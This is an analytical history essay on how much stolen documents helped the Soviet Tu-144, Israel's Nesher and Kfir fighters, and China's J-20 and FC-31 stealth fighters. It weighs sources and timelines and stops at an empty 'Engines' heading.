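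Ace's pages also covered two subsonic airliners, the Super VC-10 and the Lockheed L-1011, according to a Telegraph article quoted in Slashdot's *How the Concorde Plans Were Secretly Given To the Russians*. The article dates his recruitment to 1967. The Independent put the total at 900,000 pages, which looks like an error, since Ace would have had to deliver about 250 pages every day for ten years.

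Accounts also disagree about where Ace worked. Klein places him in the British Aircraft Corporation's factory. The historian Calder Walton, who identified him for a Channel 4 documentary in 2023, says he was an engineer at British European Airways. The airline is more likely, because a man in a British aircraft factory would have had little access to papers on an American airliner. But an airline engineer would mostly have seen what manufacturers send their customers, which is less than a factory needs to build an aircraft. No court tested the claim, and KGB officers had reason to exaggerate how much their agents produced.

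Other stories are weaker still. In 1971 a former electronics engineer at the British Aircraft Corporation told newspapers that the Soviet trade delegation had paid him £5,000 for secrets. John Britton, an apprentice in the Concorde design office at Filton in 1965, remembered a man who stayed late in the drawing library making prints from microfilm. Britton thought the man was conscientious, and grew suspicious only when he saw how much the Tu-144 looked like Concorde. Because the likeness prompted his suspicion, his memory can't show that the likeness came from theft.

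A common argument is that most of the documents arrived too late, after Soviet engineers had designed the first Tu-144. This is true by number of pages, because Ace delivered his documents in the 1970s and the prototype flew in 1968. Pavlov and the priests were active earlier, while the engineers were still working out details, but after the government had approved the design. Fabiew's contribution is harder to date because his fifteen years of spying cover the whole programme. If he obtained the plans in the early 1960s, they could have influenced the prototype.

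Stolen Concorde documents that came too late for the Tu-144 prototype may have been in time for some of the changes in the production aircraft. Tupolev developed the production aircraft alongside the prototype and gave it a new wing, a longer fuselage, different engine positions and a new undercarriage.

### Comparing the aircraft part by part

Both Concorde and the Tu-144 prototype had an ogival delta wing, a triangle whose front edges form a shallow S-curve. Anyone could copy that outline from published pictures. Pictures show much less of the camber, the slight curve of the wing's surface, and the Soviet prototype lacked the conical camber of Concorde's wing. Tupolev's engineers also had their own experience from studying two unbuilt Mach 2 bombers, the Tu-125 and Tu-135. The reference page *Tupolev Tu-144* says this work taught them about aerodynamics, heating and engine inlets.

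Tupolev replaced the wing on the production aircraft with a double delta, which has two straight sections at different angles. The new wing was cambered both along its span and from front to back. Tupolev's engineers had tested the design on a modified MiG-21 fighter, so the change can be explained without stolen documents. The new outline was less like Concorde's than the old one.

The engines differed even more. Afterburners add thrust by spraying fuel into an engine's exhaust, but they burn a lot of fuel. Concorde used its afterburners at take-off and could cruise at Mach 2 without them. The first Tu-144 engine, the NK-144, needed them throughout supersonic flight. Soviet studies had found that a supersonic airliner needed to burn no more than 1.2 kilograms of fuel per hour for each kilogram of thrust, but the NK-144 burned between 1.58 and 1.81.

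A later engine, the RD-36-51, lowered the figure to 1.22 and had no afterburner. It was a turbojet like Concorde's, but its designers began work in 1964, three years before the KGB recruited Ace. Its exhaust nozzle had a movable plug in the middle, an arrangement Concorde's engineers had considered and rejected because they were not sure they could cool it.

The position of the engines is the feature of the Tu-144 most likely to have been copied. On the prototype, they sat close together near the centre of the aircraft. By 1973, according to The New European's *The Rise and Fall of Concordski*, Tupolev had moved them outward, like Concorde's. The timing would fit the use of stolen documents, but Concorde had been flying in public since 1969, and an engineer could see where its engines were from a photograph.

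The Tu-144's air intakes are strong evidence that the stolen documents did not help. A jet engine can't take in air at supersonic speed, so the intake has to slow the air smoothly first, or the engine may surge. The Tu-144's intakes were about twice as long as Concorde's. Jean Rech, an engineer at Sud Aviation, Concorde's French builder, thought the Soviet designers had wrongly believed they needed the length to even out the airflow. Tupolev planned to cut about three metres from the intakes on a later version. Engineers who had studied Concorde's intake drawings would probably have corrected this mistake much sooner, so the Soviet designers probably either did not have the drawings in time or did not use them.

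Tupolev also tried to buy the electronic engine controls that the British company Lucas made for Concorde. Export rules prevented the sale because the equipment could also have gone into military aircraft. The Soviets evidently could not build a copy from whatever documents they had on these controls.

The Tu-144's canards, small wings near the nose, were not copied from Concorde, which had none. A delta-winged aircraft gets more lift for landing by lowering the flaps at the back of its wings, but this also pushes the nose down. The canards folded out behind the cockpit and held the nose up, so the Tu-144 could land more slowly. The design for the Tu-135, a bomber that was never built, already included canards. *Tupolev Tu-144* says that Tupolev added them to the Tu-144 after the Paris crash of 1973, but this must be wrong, because Klein describes them on the aircraft that crashed.

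The Soviets devised their own cabin cooling and insulation for the Tu-144, and it was worse than Concorde's. Supersonic flight heats an aircraft's skin to well over 100°C, so the cabin needs strong cooling. Concorde used its fuel to absorb heat from the cabin air. The Tu-144 cooled the cabin air with turbines and used the flow of spent air as insulation. This insulation system was very noisy, and the afterburners added to the noise, which averaged 90 to 95 decibels. Passengers sitting two seats apart had to pass each other notes.

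The effect of stolen documents on the Tu-144's structure is harder to judge. Soviet factories milled large parts of the aircraft from single slabs of aluminium alloy, some more than 19 metres long. A stolen drawing could have suggested this method, but it could not have improved the alloy. The slabs contained flaws that inspectors missed, and once a crack began at a flaw, nothing in the design stopped it from spreading for metres.

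The French found Pavlov carrying plans of Concorde's anti-lock brakes, but the Tu-144 does not seem to have gained much from such papers. Like very few other airliners of its time, it needed a parachute to help it stop. This does not prove its brakes were poor, because Concorde could also slow down by reversing its engines' thrust, and the Tu-144 could not.

### Did the West plant false data?

According to a popular story, Western intelligence knew about the spying and fed the Soviets false designs, which helped cause the Paris crash. In October 1981 a former spy told the BBC programme *Newsnight* that the Soviets may have received incorrect information about Concorde, which may have contributed to the crash. The story is plausible in one respect, because Western services had known about the spying since the mid-1960s and so had time to arrange a deception.

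There is little else to support it. A false figure would have done harm only if Soviet engineers had built it into the aircraft without noticing, and they could have caught it in the MiG-21 tests or in more than four years of flights. The crash also has several other explanations. On 3 June 1973 the Soviet pilot climbed steeply, levelled off violently and went into a dive, and the aircraft broke up. Fourteen people died, eight of them on the ground. *Supersonic Spies*, an American television documentary whose transcript Bell (1999) reproduces in part, attributes the crash to a French Mirage that was flying nearby to photograph the Tu-144's canards, which would mean the French were trying to copy a Soviet design. A French investigator admitted in the film that nobody had warned the Soviet crew.

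The inquiry settles little. nmt.waw.pl (2023), a Polish history of the aircraft, reports that investigators found no sabotage, fire, engine failure or technical fault. That would count against planted data if the inquiry had been independent. However, Howard Moon, an American intelligence analyst who wrote a book on the Tu-144, believed that the Soviet government had agreed to keep quiet about the Mirage and the French government had agreed in return not to blame the aircraft's structure. If so, the investigators would have reported no structural fault whether or not there was one.

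Some Soviet engineers later blamed the structure. Iosif Fridlyander, an expert on aluminium alloys, thought defects in the metal had led to the break-up, and another engineer wrote that the load at the moment of failure was below the design limit. This fits a 1976 laboratory test in which an airframe cracked at 70% of its design load. Because the flaws came from Soviet metal, they can be explained without Western deception.

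### Why the Tu-144 failed, and whether documents could have saved it

The crash delayed the programme by years. According to the Polish history, it also persuaded some Soviet officials that they could not win the race with Concorde. When passenger flights began, Aeroflot flew one a week on a single route of about two hours between Moscow and Alma-Ata, the capital of Soviet Kazakhstan. It ran only 55 scheduled passenger flights in all. The National Interest's *Tu-144* judges that the aircraft served no significant purpose on that route.

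The production model that carried passengers had more than 226 failures in about 181 hours of commercial flying. On one flight in January 1978, more than 20 systems failed, and the crew eventually stuffed a pillow into an alarm siren that would not switch off. The chief designer and two deputy ministers had to go to the airport before every flight and decide whether the aircraft could leave. In May 1978, a new long-range version caught fire on a test flight and crash-landed, killing two engineers. Passenger service ended about a week later. The aircraft carried freight for a while, and the government cancelled the programme in 1983.

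Better documents could have fixed some of these problems. Concorde's intake drawings would probably have saved weight and length, and its air-conditioning designs might have made the cabin a little quieter. Engine designs would have helped much less. Early Tu-144s could fly only about 2,500 kilometres, against 6,470 for Concorde, because their engines burned too much fuel. Soviet engineers had known how low fuel consumption had to be since before Tupolev got the job. They lacked an engine that reliably met that figure, and a factory needs more than drawings to make one. Even the improved engine had a disc break in flight in 1980, and one destroyed itself on a test stand in 1981.

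The engineers also had little time to read the documents. Hackaday's *Cold War Spying and the Questionable Use of Smuggled Blueprints* (2023) argues that the papers were of limited use at best to an already overburdened team. Tupolev's bureau was also designing other airliners and two bombers. An engineer who studied a hundred of Ace's pages a day would have needed 900 working days to finish, and someone would then have had to adapt the material to different metal, engines and electronics. Alexander Poukhov, one of the Tu-144's designers, said in 1998 that the aircraft had been ten or even fifteen years ahead of the country's capabilities.

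The stolen documents probably saved a few months at most, and possibly no time at all. The time from theft to first use cannot be measured, because nobody has shown which part of the Tu-144 first used the stolen material. Even a perfect copy of Concorde might not have been worth having. Klein notes that Concorde's makers built only 20 of the 200 aircraft they had projected in 1967, and never recovered the public money that went into it.

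## What did Israel gain from the Swiss plans of the Mirage?

Israel had flown the French Mirage III fighter since 1962, including in the Six-Day War of June 1967, before it bought plans for the aircraft's engine from a Swiss engineer. The stolen papers described how to manufacture the engine, which Israel could not easily learn by flying the aircraft. Writers still disagree about how much the papers helped, because Dassault, the French company that designed the Mirage, may have secretly supplied the rest of the aircraft.

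### The embargo and the 50 undelivered aircraft

The Mirage 5, the next version of the fighter, was partly an Israeli idea. Michel writes in *Israel's "Young Lion"* that Dassault developed it for attacking ground targets after a request from Israel in 1966. The weather over the Middle East is usually clear, so the Israelis were willing to give up the radar for more fuel and bombs. They ordered 50 and paid $200 million for them, according to the Jewish Telegraphic Agency (JTA).

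In June 1967 France placed an embargo on arms for Israel and kept the 50 Mirages. Israel had lost about 60 aircraft in the war and had no quick way to replace them. Jewish Virtual Library describes a further embargo after Israeli commandos raided Beirut airport in December 1968. According to Station Haxo, a French website, the rules were so convoluted that they blocked aircraft but not spare parts. The French air force eventually took the 50 Mirages, although their simple electronics suited desert skies better than those of northern France.

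### What Frauenknecht sold

Alfred Frauenknecht was a department head at Sulzer, an engineering company in Winterthur. Sulzer built the Mirage's Atar engine for the Swiss air force under licence from its designer, the French state company Snecma. At his trial in 1971, JTA reported, Frauenknecht said he had first met Israelis in 1966, at a study group that Snecma organised in Paris. In April 1968 an Israeli general met him at a Zurich hotel and begged him for help. Frauenknecht tried to persuade his superior, a Swiss air force colonel, to exchange information with the Israelis. When that failed, he began to supply information himself.

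His duties included destroying plans once Sulzer had microfilmed them. He burned waste paper instead and packed the originals in crates, along with models and some engine parts. A barge took them across the Rhine at night to West Germany, where Israeli agents collected them. JTA's *Israelis Have No Comment on Report That Stolen Mirage III Plans Were Bought*, published in the days after his arrest in September 1969, dates the first deliveries to the autumn of 1968 and puts the total at 20 crates.

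Frauenknecht put the haul at 24 crates and about 200,000 documents. NZPA-Reuter's *Mirage Plans*, a wire report from the trial, gives a weight of more than two tons, or roughly ten grams a document, which is plausible for a mix of typed pages and drawings. The same report puts his payment at 85,000 Swiss francs, but that figure is probably missing a digit. According to JTA, the judges gave the sum as 860,000 francs, which matches the $200,000 in other reports, so Israel paid about a dollar a document. The judges concluded that greed had not driven him, though he had been interested in becoming rich, and sentenced him to four and a half years' hard labour.

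The crates also held tooling instructions, which are more useful to a factory than general drawings. A drawing of a jet engine's compressor disc, for example, usually doesn't show how to hold the disc while cutting it, which cutter to use, or what order of cuts will keep the metal from warping. A factory with only the drawing has to learn this by spoiling discs, and a slightly wrong disc may pass inspection and then break in flight. Frauenknecht also reportedly supplied plans for the machines needed to make the engine's parts, so the Israelis could order or build the right equipment before starting production.

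Sulzer was a useful place to steal such papers from because it had needed to set up production of a foreign company's engine, as Israel wanted to do. Its files probably contained details that Snecma's own workshops had no reason to write down.

### Engine or whole aircraft?

Many accounts say Frauenknecht handed over plans for the whole aircraft. The ANU Museum in Tel Aviv writes that he passed on the full plans for producing a Mirage 5. JTA's report of the verdict described material "extensively documenting the manufacture of the Mirage 3-C", which also seems to cover more than an engine.

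The Swiss attorney general, however, spoke of plans, models and tooling instructions for engines, and Frauenknecht testified that the documents described how to build the Atar. The documents were much more likely to be for the engine, since Sulzer made engines. The Swiss air force flew a version of the Mirage III and Switzerland had not bought the Mirage 5, so a Sulzer engineer had no obvious reason to have the Mirage 5's airframe drawings. The phrase in the verdict report could be a journalist's shorthand for the engine, and later writers could then have linked the 200,000 documents to the aircraft that Israel went on to build.

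Israel also needed airframe plans, which must have come from somebody else. According to Jewish Virtual Library, Israel acquired the Mirage 5 blueprints privately from Dassault and obtained the engine blueprints by espionage, which fits the trial evidence. Dassault was a private company, and Israel had been its main foreign customer for the Mirage III. Snecma belonged to the French government, which had imposed the embargo, so it would have found it harder to help secretly. That would explain why an Israeli general was asking a Swiss engineer for engine plans in April 1968 even if Dassault was already cooperating.

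### From the crates to the Nesher

Israel Aircraft Industries (IAI), the state aircraft company, called its Mirage 5 the Nesher and had delivered 51 single-seat fighters and ten trainers by early 1974. The Nesher had the same airframe as the French aircraft, with Israeli electronics and a British ejection seat. It could fly further than the Mirage III but was heavier, and Michel writes that Israeli pilots did not particularly like it, but they claimed more than a hundred kills with it in the Yom Kippur War of October 1973.

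The time to use depends on which event and which date one accepts:

| Event | Date | Time since autumn 1968 |
|---|---|---|
| First flight, earlier date | September 1969 | About 1 year |
| First delivery to the air force | May 1971 | About 2 years 7 months |
| First flight, later date | September 1971 | About 3 years |
| Entry into service | 1972 | 3 to 4 years |

The later flight date is hard to accept, because it would mean the air force received its first Nesher four months before any Nesher flew. Michel dates the first flight of the Kfir, the Nesher's successor, to September 1971, while most writers date it to June 1973. Somebody has probably assigned one aircraft's date to another.

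The earlier date is more believable for the aircraft's first flight, but not for the first use of the stolen plans. IAI had previously built only a simple French jet trainer under licence, and even an experienced company could hardly have equipped a factory, made a fighter engine and flown it within a year of receiving the first crates. If a prototype flew in September 1969, it almost certainly had a French-built engine and so did not use Frauenknecht's papers. By the strict definition, the time to use ends when an Israeli-made Atar first flew, and that date is unknown. If the first Neshers delivered in May 1971 had such engines, the time to use was at most about two years and seven months.

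### The American engine

Israel soon stopped needing the Atar. In 1969 it began to receive American F-4 Phantoms, along with a licence to build their engine, the more powerful General Electric J79. IAI fitted the J79 to the Mirage airframe to make the Kfir. The engineers had to shorten and widen the rear fuselage, enlarge the air intakes, add another intake at the base of the tail and wrap the engine in a titanium heat shield. Michel says cooling problems delayed the Kfir's entry into service until 1975, though the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) says two squadrons received it from 1974. IAI built between 212 and about 220 Kfirs.

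David Ivry, a former commander of the Israeli air force, told HistoryNet that "the engine determines the aircraft", so a Mirage with a different engine was an entirely new machine. That gives IAI a little too much credit, since the Kfir kept the Mirage's general shape. But none of the stolen engine instructions applied to the Kfir's J79 engine, so they could help with it only through whatever workers had learned while using them.

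According to MiGFlug's *IAI Nesher and Kfir* (2026), the US State Department had to approve every export of the Kfir because of its legally acquired engine, and the Carter administration blocked a sale of 24 to Ecuador worth about $150 million. Israel had meanwhile sold its used Neshers, which still had the Atar engine, to Argentina.

### Did Dassault supply the aircraft?

In the rival account, Dassault quietly helped Israel build the Nesher, and the spy story concealed this. The mildest version is that Dassault supplied documents and equipment. A retired IAI executive told HistoryNet that IAI built the Nesher with plans, tools and jigs (frames that hold parts in position during assembly) from Dassault, under an agreement to follow Dassault's drawings exactly. Smithsonian magazine's *The Lion That Never Roared* also mentions licensed blueprints, tools and jigs. Gary Rashba wrote both articles,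 so the second adds little independent support.

Ivry was also sceptical of the stolen blueprints because, he said, Israeli engineers had worked closely with the French on designing the Mirage's ground-attack features and other parts. So they probably knew the aircraft well and already had some drawings of it. But this doesn't show that they knew how to make the engine, and it doesn't contradict Frauenknecht's confession, which was about the engine.

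The aviation authors Doug Dildy and Pablo Calcaterra go further. In their account, as summarised by MiGFlug, Dassault supplied jigs, fixtures and airframe components under a licensing arrangement made in January 1968, and shipped the first bare airframes from France. The arrangement involved a partnership between IAI and the American aircraft company North American Rockwell. Dildy and Calcaterra also think that Israel got detailed information on the Atar engine through Sulzer and combined it with study of the engines in its existing Mirages. Their research therefore counts against the story that Frauenknecht supplied the whole aircraft, but supports the narrower one told at his trial.

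According to the most extreme account, France supplied practically everything. *Mirages I*, a long aviation forum discussion, includes the testimony of Gene Salvay, an American designer whom Rockwell sent to Israel in 1970 to help fit the J79 engine. In a 2001 magazine interview, he reportedly described American technicians assembling Mirages delivered from France. Contributors also mention a French manufacturer's plate on a Nesher displayed in Israel. IAI acknowledges one French kit, and the dispute is over whether there were dozens.

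Some of the circumstantial evidence is good. France was selling Mirages to Arab countries and had reason to hide any help to Israel, while Israel gained a reputation for ingenuity. Salvay was also an eyewitness with no evident stake in the quarrel. The number of Neshers is suggestive too. IAI delivered 51 single-seat fighters, close to the 50 that Israel had lost to the embargo, but it could have chosen to build about that many to replace them.

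Retellings differ in their details. A contributor to a forum thread started by Spinners (2016) says that American C-141 transports carried the Mirages in parts. In *IAI Nesher and Mirage 5*, maxs75 quotes a version in which larger C-5s carried them in crates and the United States paid. These differences suggest that people changed the story as they repeated it, though they don't disprove the deliveries.

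It is also unclear whether Israel had a licence. Boyne (*Air Force Magazine*, 2013) mentions "covert sympathy" for Israel within Dassault but says that IAI produced the Kfir without a valid airframe licence. FAS calls the Nesher an unlicensed copy. These statements are weaker evidence than they seem, because an outsider could not tell a secret agreement from no agreement.

The spy story can't have been only a cover, because Israel paid for a large quantity of genuine documents and Frauenknecht went to prison. If Dassault had already been sending complete aircraft with engines, the Israelis would have had little need to run such a risk in Switzerland, except to secure spare parts or a later supply of engines. Most likely, Dassault helped with the airframes, perhaps supplying some finished ones, and the engine instructions came from Switzerland.

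### What would settle the dispute

The surviving aircraft would be the best evidence. Argentina bought 39 Neshers, so researchers could examine some without relying on Israel for access. If most of the airframes had French plates and production marks on their main sections, that would suggest IAI assembled them from French parts. French marks on only one or two would support IAI's own account. A plate identifies only the maker of the part it is attached to, so an inspector would need to check the wings and fuselage separately.

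Dassault's production records would show whether the factory made more Mirage 5 fuselages than it admitted selling, and Rockwell's files might contain the agreement of January 1968. The decisive evidence about the Swiss papers is in the engines, whose serial numbers and inspection stamps would show whether Israel manufactured complete Atars, made only replacement parts, or used engines that France had delivered.

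### What the plans were worth

The Kfir provides a rough upper limit on the time the Swiss plans saved. If Israel had been unable to get enough Atars from France and had not received Frauenknecht's papers, it would have had to wait for the J79. Its first home-built Mirage would then have entered service in 1974 or 1975 instead of 1971 or 1972, a delay of two to four years. That period included the 1973 war, so the time saved mattered more to Israel than its length suggests.

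The true saving was probably smaller. Without an Atar to copy, IAI would have started the Kfir sooner or put more people on it, and Israel could have asked Washington for more Phantoms. If France supplied most of the Neshers' engines, the plans may have saved no time, though they would still have helped Israel maintain the engines.

Frauenknecht's lawyer argued that the information was hardly secret, because many countries flew the Mirage or made it under licence. According to JTA's *Swiss Prosecutor Demands 7 Year Prison Term for Frauenkhecht*, the prosecutor replied that other countries would now hesitate to give Switzerland modern weapons or licences to build them. Both could have been right, since a licence depends on trust even when several companies hold the same drawings.

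Building the Nesher and the Kfir did not teach IAI to design a fighter. Late in 1974, a small IAI team began work on the Arieh, meant to match the American F-15 and F-16. The team's leader, Ovadia Harari, recalled in *Smithsonian* that engineers used phrases such as "reduced radar signature" without the knowledge behind them. They started from the shape of the Kfir and went through more than 30 variations. The project eventually led to the Lavi fighter. A prototype flew in 1986, but the government cancelled the Lavi a year later because it cost too much.

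## How much did stolen F-35 and F-22 data shape China's stealth fighters?

Chinese military hackers stole files on the F-35 and the F-22, and a businessman who helped them admitted his role in an American court. The evidence that the files shaped China's own stealth fighters is much weaker. No public document connects a stolen drawing to a part of a Chinese aircraft, and the earliest known F-35 thefts came at most a few years before the first of these aircraft flew.

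The F-22 entered service in 2005. The F-35, a single-engine fighter that the United States is building with eight partner countries, first flew in December 2006 and entered service with the US Marine Corps in July 2015. China's J-20, a large twin-engine fighter, first flew in January 2011. The smaller FC-31, often called the J-31, first flew in October 2012. Its successor is the J-35.

### The intrusions reported in 2009

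In April 2009, Gorman, Cole and Dreazen reported in the Wall Street Journal article *Computer Spies Breach Fighter-Jet Project* that intruders had copied several terabytes of data on the design and electronics of the F-35, then better known as the Joint Strike Fighter. Six current and former officials confirmed repeated break-ins going back to at least 2007. The intruders got in through the networks of two or three contractors. They reached the system that diagnoses maintenance faults in flight, but officials said the flight controls and sensors were not connected to the public internet.

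The thieves encrypted the data as they copied it, so investigators could not tell exactly what they had taken.

According to Defense Industry Daily's *Reports of Cyberthefts From F-35 Program*, Lockheed Martin, the lead contractor, called the Journal's account of successful attacks incorrect, and its finance chief then said the company knew of no breach of classified information. A senior defence official told the Associated Press that hackers had breached the programme nearly two years earlier without reaching classified material. Both the Journal and the finance chief could have been right, because an aircraft programme produces many sensitive but unclassified documents.

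The evidence of who did it was weaker. Investigators traced the break-ins to Chinese internet addresses and to digital fingerprints from earlier attacks, but the official who spoke to the Associated Press said it was not clear who was responsible. Dorothy Denning, a professor at the Naval Postgraduate School, pointed out in Scientific American's *Unknown hackers steal details on U.S. Joint Strike Fighter project* that somebody could have hacked computers in China to make China look guilty. The Chinese embassy called the allegations "intentionally fabricated".

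### The NSA's slides

On 17 January 2015 the German magazine Der Spiegel published slides by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American electronic intelligence service, that its former contractor Edward Snowden had taken. In the slides, included in Der Spiegel's *Analysis of Chinese Methods and Performed Actions* (2015), the NSA blames China and lists what Chinese hackers had obtained: the numbers and types of modules in a radar, and engine schematics covering methods for cooling gases, treatments for leading and trailing edges, and maps of heating on the "aft deck", the rear upper surface. According to The Diplomat's *New Snowden Documents Reveal Chinese Behind F-35 Hack* (2015), the NSA put the amount of stolen F-35 data at many terabytes.

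These slides are better evidence than the 2009 newspaper reports, because the agency wrote them for colleagues with security clearances, not to persuade the public. However, the branch that wrote them was promoting its own countermeasures against hackers, which gave it some reason to present the damage as severe. The Snowden Archive's record for the NSA's *Chinese Exfiltrate Sensitive Military Technology* (2015) dates the slides to 2011, so the hackers had the radar and engine data by then. The slides don't show whether the hackers had it before the J-20 flew in January of that year.

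### Su Bin and the two officers

The best documented thefts are those of Su Bin, a Chinese businessman with a home in Canada whose company, Beijing Lode Technology, worked in aviation. Between 2008 and 2014 he worked with two hackers whom American prosecutors identified as Chinese air force officers. The security analyst Jeffrey Carr (2014) calls the arrangement "Espionage-as-a-Service" in *Su Bin, Lode-Tech, And Privatizing Cyber Espionage In The PRC*.

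The U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016) describes how the group worked. One officer broke into a company's network and sent Su lists of file names. Su marked the files worth stealing, and later translated and assessed what the officer had copied. In January 2010, Su returned a 1,467-page list of files on the C-17, a Boeing military transport aircraft, with 146 files and folders highlighted. Nineteen of the highlighted names mentioned tests. The officer claimed the group had taken 85,000 files on the C-17. Segal, of the Council on Foreign Relations, gives a total of 630,000 stolen files, but the two figures probably count different things.

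Nicolas DeSimini, one of two engineers who identified stolen fighter documents for the court, had led the technical work on the launcher that pushes missiles out of the F-22's internal weapons bay. In April 2010 one of the officers sent Su photographs of a training presentation that DeSimini's team had prepared by March 2004, while the air force was still testing the aircraft. Its more than 140 pages included schematics, a cross-section, performance figures and instructions for removing and installing the launcher. The FBI showed DeSimini five images from it, and he said a reader could use the presentation to reverse-engineer much of the work on the launcher. That is plausible for one mechanism, but the presentation would reveal little about the rest of the F-22.

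John Korstian, a retired Lockheed engineer, had written the F-35's flight test plan. The plan took 59,959 hours of work and set out how many aircraft, flights and hours the tests would need, which instruments they would use and how engineers would measure the aircraft's limits. Su emailed a copy, partly translated into Chinese, to one of the officers on 3 May 2012.

Lockheed had finalised the plan in August 2001, but the hackers had evidently found a later edition. Korstian noticed that Su's copy contained pictures of a Boeing 737 that Lockheed had converted to test the F-35's electronics, and that aircraft did not exist in 2001. The cover page and export certificate number were also different, though the text matched the original.

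Su wrote in his emails that such material would let China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders" (Defense News, *Chinese Businessman Pleads Guilty of Spying on F-35 and F-22*, 2016). He had reason to praise the data, since he was writing to his partners and hoped to make money from it. An FBI agent conceded in an affidavit that the group could have exaggerated its success, but said there was evidence that it had succeeded "to some degree", according to a news report reposted by cyberinfocts (2014).

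Su admitted in his guilty plea, which the department announced in *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack*, that the group had stolen the F-22 and F-35 documents, and a judge sentenced him to 46 months in prison. His plea does not establish that an aircraft factory used the documents. Su showed the C-17 files to experts in China and put prices on categories of data, which suggests that the officers did not simply pass everything to the country's designers.

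### The Australian subcontractor

In October 2017 the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's electronic intelligence agency, described the theft of about 30 gigabytes of data from an aerospace company with about 50 employees. The hacker had "full, unfettered access" to the company's network in 2016, according to iTnews' *Hacked Aussie Defence firm lost fighter jet, bomb, ship plans*. The stolen files covered the F-35, two other aircraft, a guided bomb and several Australian warships. Technology Decisions' *'Alf' stole 30 GB of sensitive military data* describes them as commercially sensitive but not classified.

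The agency suspected a state or a skilled hacking group but did not name one. The theft came more than five years after the J-20's first flight and nearly four years after the FC-31's. If China was responsible, the data could have helped with later changes to these aircraft or with defending against the F-35, but not with the original design of either aircraft.

### Why the volumes range from gigabytes to 50 terabytes

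The NSA said Chinese hackers had taken 50 terabytes of data in total from American defence systems. Press reports, including one by Security Affairs, often give that figure for the F-35 alone. The total also included data on the B-2 bomber, the F-22, a space-based laser, naval missiles and submarines, as well as the records of 33,000 air force officers.

| Published volume | What it covers | Origin of the figure |
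|---|---|---|
| About 220 megabytes | F-22 files in the Su Bin case | American investigators |
| 30 gigabytes | Several Australian defence projects, including the F-35 | Australian Signals Directorate |
| Several terabytes | F-35 data copied from contractors from 2007 | Officials who spoke to the Wall Street Journal |
| Many terabytes | F-35 data the NSA believed China had | NSA slides |
| 10 to 20 terabytes | Data from the Pentagon's unclassified network in 2006, with no stated link to the F-35 | CSIS's *Survey of Suspected Chinese Linked Espionage in the United States since 2000* (2022) |
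| 50 terabytes | All Chinese thefts from American defence systems | NSA slides |

So the figures do not contradict one another, and the size of a theft is a poor guide to its value. A fault-diagnosis system can produce large files that would not help anyone design a wing, while Korstian's test plan would fit on a memory stick. In the Su Bin case, the government valued seven C-17 manuals at about $1.9 million, the cost of writing them at $200 an hour. At the same rate, the F-35 test plan would have cost about $12 million to write.

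### Which thefts came early enough?

Designers settle an aircraft's outline years before it flies. After that, they can still change its sensors, software and weapons, but moving the wing or engines means redesigning much of the structure.

| Date | Theft | Aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| 2007–2008 | Intruders copy F-35 data from contractors | |
| April 2010 | Su receives photographs of the F-22 launcher presentation | |
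| January 2011 | | The J-20 first flies |
| By 2011 | The NSA lists radar and engine data as stolen | |
| May 2012 | Su emails the F-35 test plan | |
| October 2012 | | The FC-31 first flies |
| July 2015 | | The F-35 enters service |
| 2016 | An unidentified hacker copies the Australian files | |
| 2017 | | The J-20 enters service |

Lockheed finalised the F-35's test plan five years and four months before the first aircraft flew, while engineers were still designing it. If the Chinese teams worked at a similar pace, the J-20 would have reached the same point in September 2005 and the FC-31 in June 2007. By this rough comparison, the known F-35 intrusions would have come too late to influence the J-20's outline, but just in time to influence some of the FC-31's.

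This comparison assumes that Chinese and American programmes run alike, and it depends on when investigators noticed the intruders. Officials dated the thefts to "at least" 2007, so they may have started earlier. The F-22 is a more likely influence on the J-20's early design than the F-35, since it had been flying since the 1990s, but the stolen F-22 documents with public dates reached Su only nine months before the J-20 flew.

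Data stolen between 2007 and 2012 could have affected later changes to the J-20, even if it came too late for the first version. A revised J-20 that flew in March 2014 had modified air intakes and a new housing for an infrared sensor under the nose. Similarly, documents that came too late for the first Tu-144 could have helped with the production version.

### Shape

Most popular claims of copying rest on photographs. The Washington Free Beacon cites photo comparisons of the F-35 and the J-20 as showing "remarkable similarities". The two jets do have similar noses, outward-leaning tail fins and internal weapons bays.

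Some of the resemblance follows from physics. A radar detects an aircraft by the energy reflected back to it, so designers of stealth aircraft try to send that energy in other directions. Vertical sides and fins reflect strongly towards a radar at the same height, which is why stealth fighters have sloping sides and leaning fins. Straight edges reflect in narrow beams, so designers line up the edges of the wings and tail to produce only a few of them. Missiles hanging under a wing would also reflect energy back to the radar, so designers put them inside the aircraft. Two teams who had never seen each other's drawings would probably make many of the same choices.

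The J-20 also has canards and a delta wing, while the F-22 and F-35 have tailplanes, a difference that is hard to explain as copying. Its air intakes resemble the F-35's, with a bump in place of the usual gap between the intake and the fuselage. But the JF-17, a fighter that China developed with Pakistan, was flying with bump intakes by 2006, before the earliest known F-35 intrusions.

The FC-31 looks much more like the F-35, with the same arrangement of wings, tailplanes and fins. The most obvious difference is that it has two engines instead of one. It is also slimmer, because Lockheed had to make the F-35 wide enough for a version that lands vertically using a large fan behind the cockpit, and the FC-31 had no such version. Chinese designers were therefore adapting the layout to their own needs. They could have seen that layout without hacking, because Lockheed's demonstrator for the F-35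 flew in public in 2000. Stolen files would have helped more with measurements that photographs do not show, such as the exact curves of the surface.

### Sensors, coatings and software

Like the F-35, the J-20 has an infrared sensor behind flat windows under its nose and small infrared cameras around its body. The designers had more freedom with these sensors than with the aircraft's outline, so the resemblance is better evidence of American influence. But Lockheed and Northrop Grumman had advertised both systems for years, and a competitor could have taken the idea from their marketing.

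The radar entry on the NSA's slide is more specific. Modern fighter radars have hundreds of small modules that each transmit and receive. From their number and types, a Chinese engineer could work out roughly what power the Americans had achieved, and so what to aim for. A factory would still have to make the chips inside the modules, and the slide does not mention manufacturing data. The Free Beacon's account goes beyond the slide by naming two F-35 sensors as the likely subjects, but one of them, which it describes as a radar, is a set of infrared cameras.

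There is less public evidence on coatings. The "leading and trailing edge treatments" on the slide could be radar-absorbing materials on wing edges, but they appear under engine schematics and may refer to parts of the engine or its exhaust. None of the published breaches includes a coating formula or instructions for applying one. Officials maintained that the most sensitive data was on separate networks, and if that was true, coating formulas were probably stored there.

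No one has published evidence that China obtained the F-35's source code, either. The aircraft relied on 7.5 million lines of code in 2009, and much of its value to a pilot comes from software that merges the readings of several sensors into one picture. Gorman and colleagues' sources said the intruders got into the maintenance system but could not reach the sensors. Chinese programmers would have had trouble reusing the code anyway, because they wrote for different computers and sensors.

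### Engines and what followed

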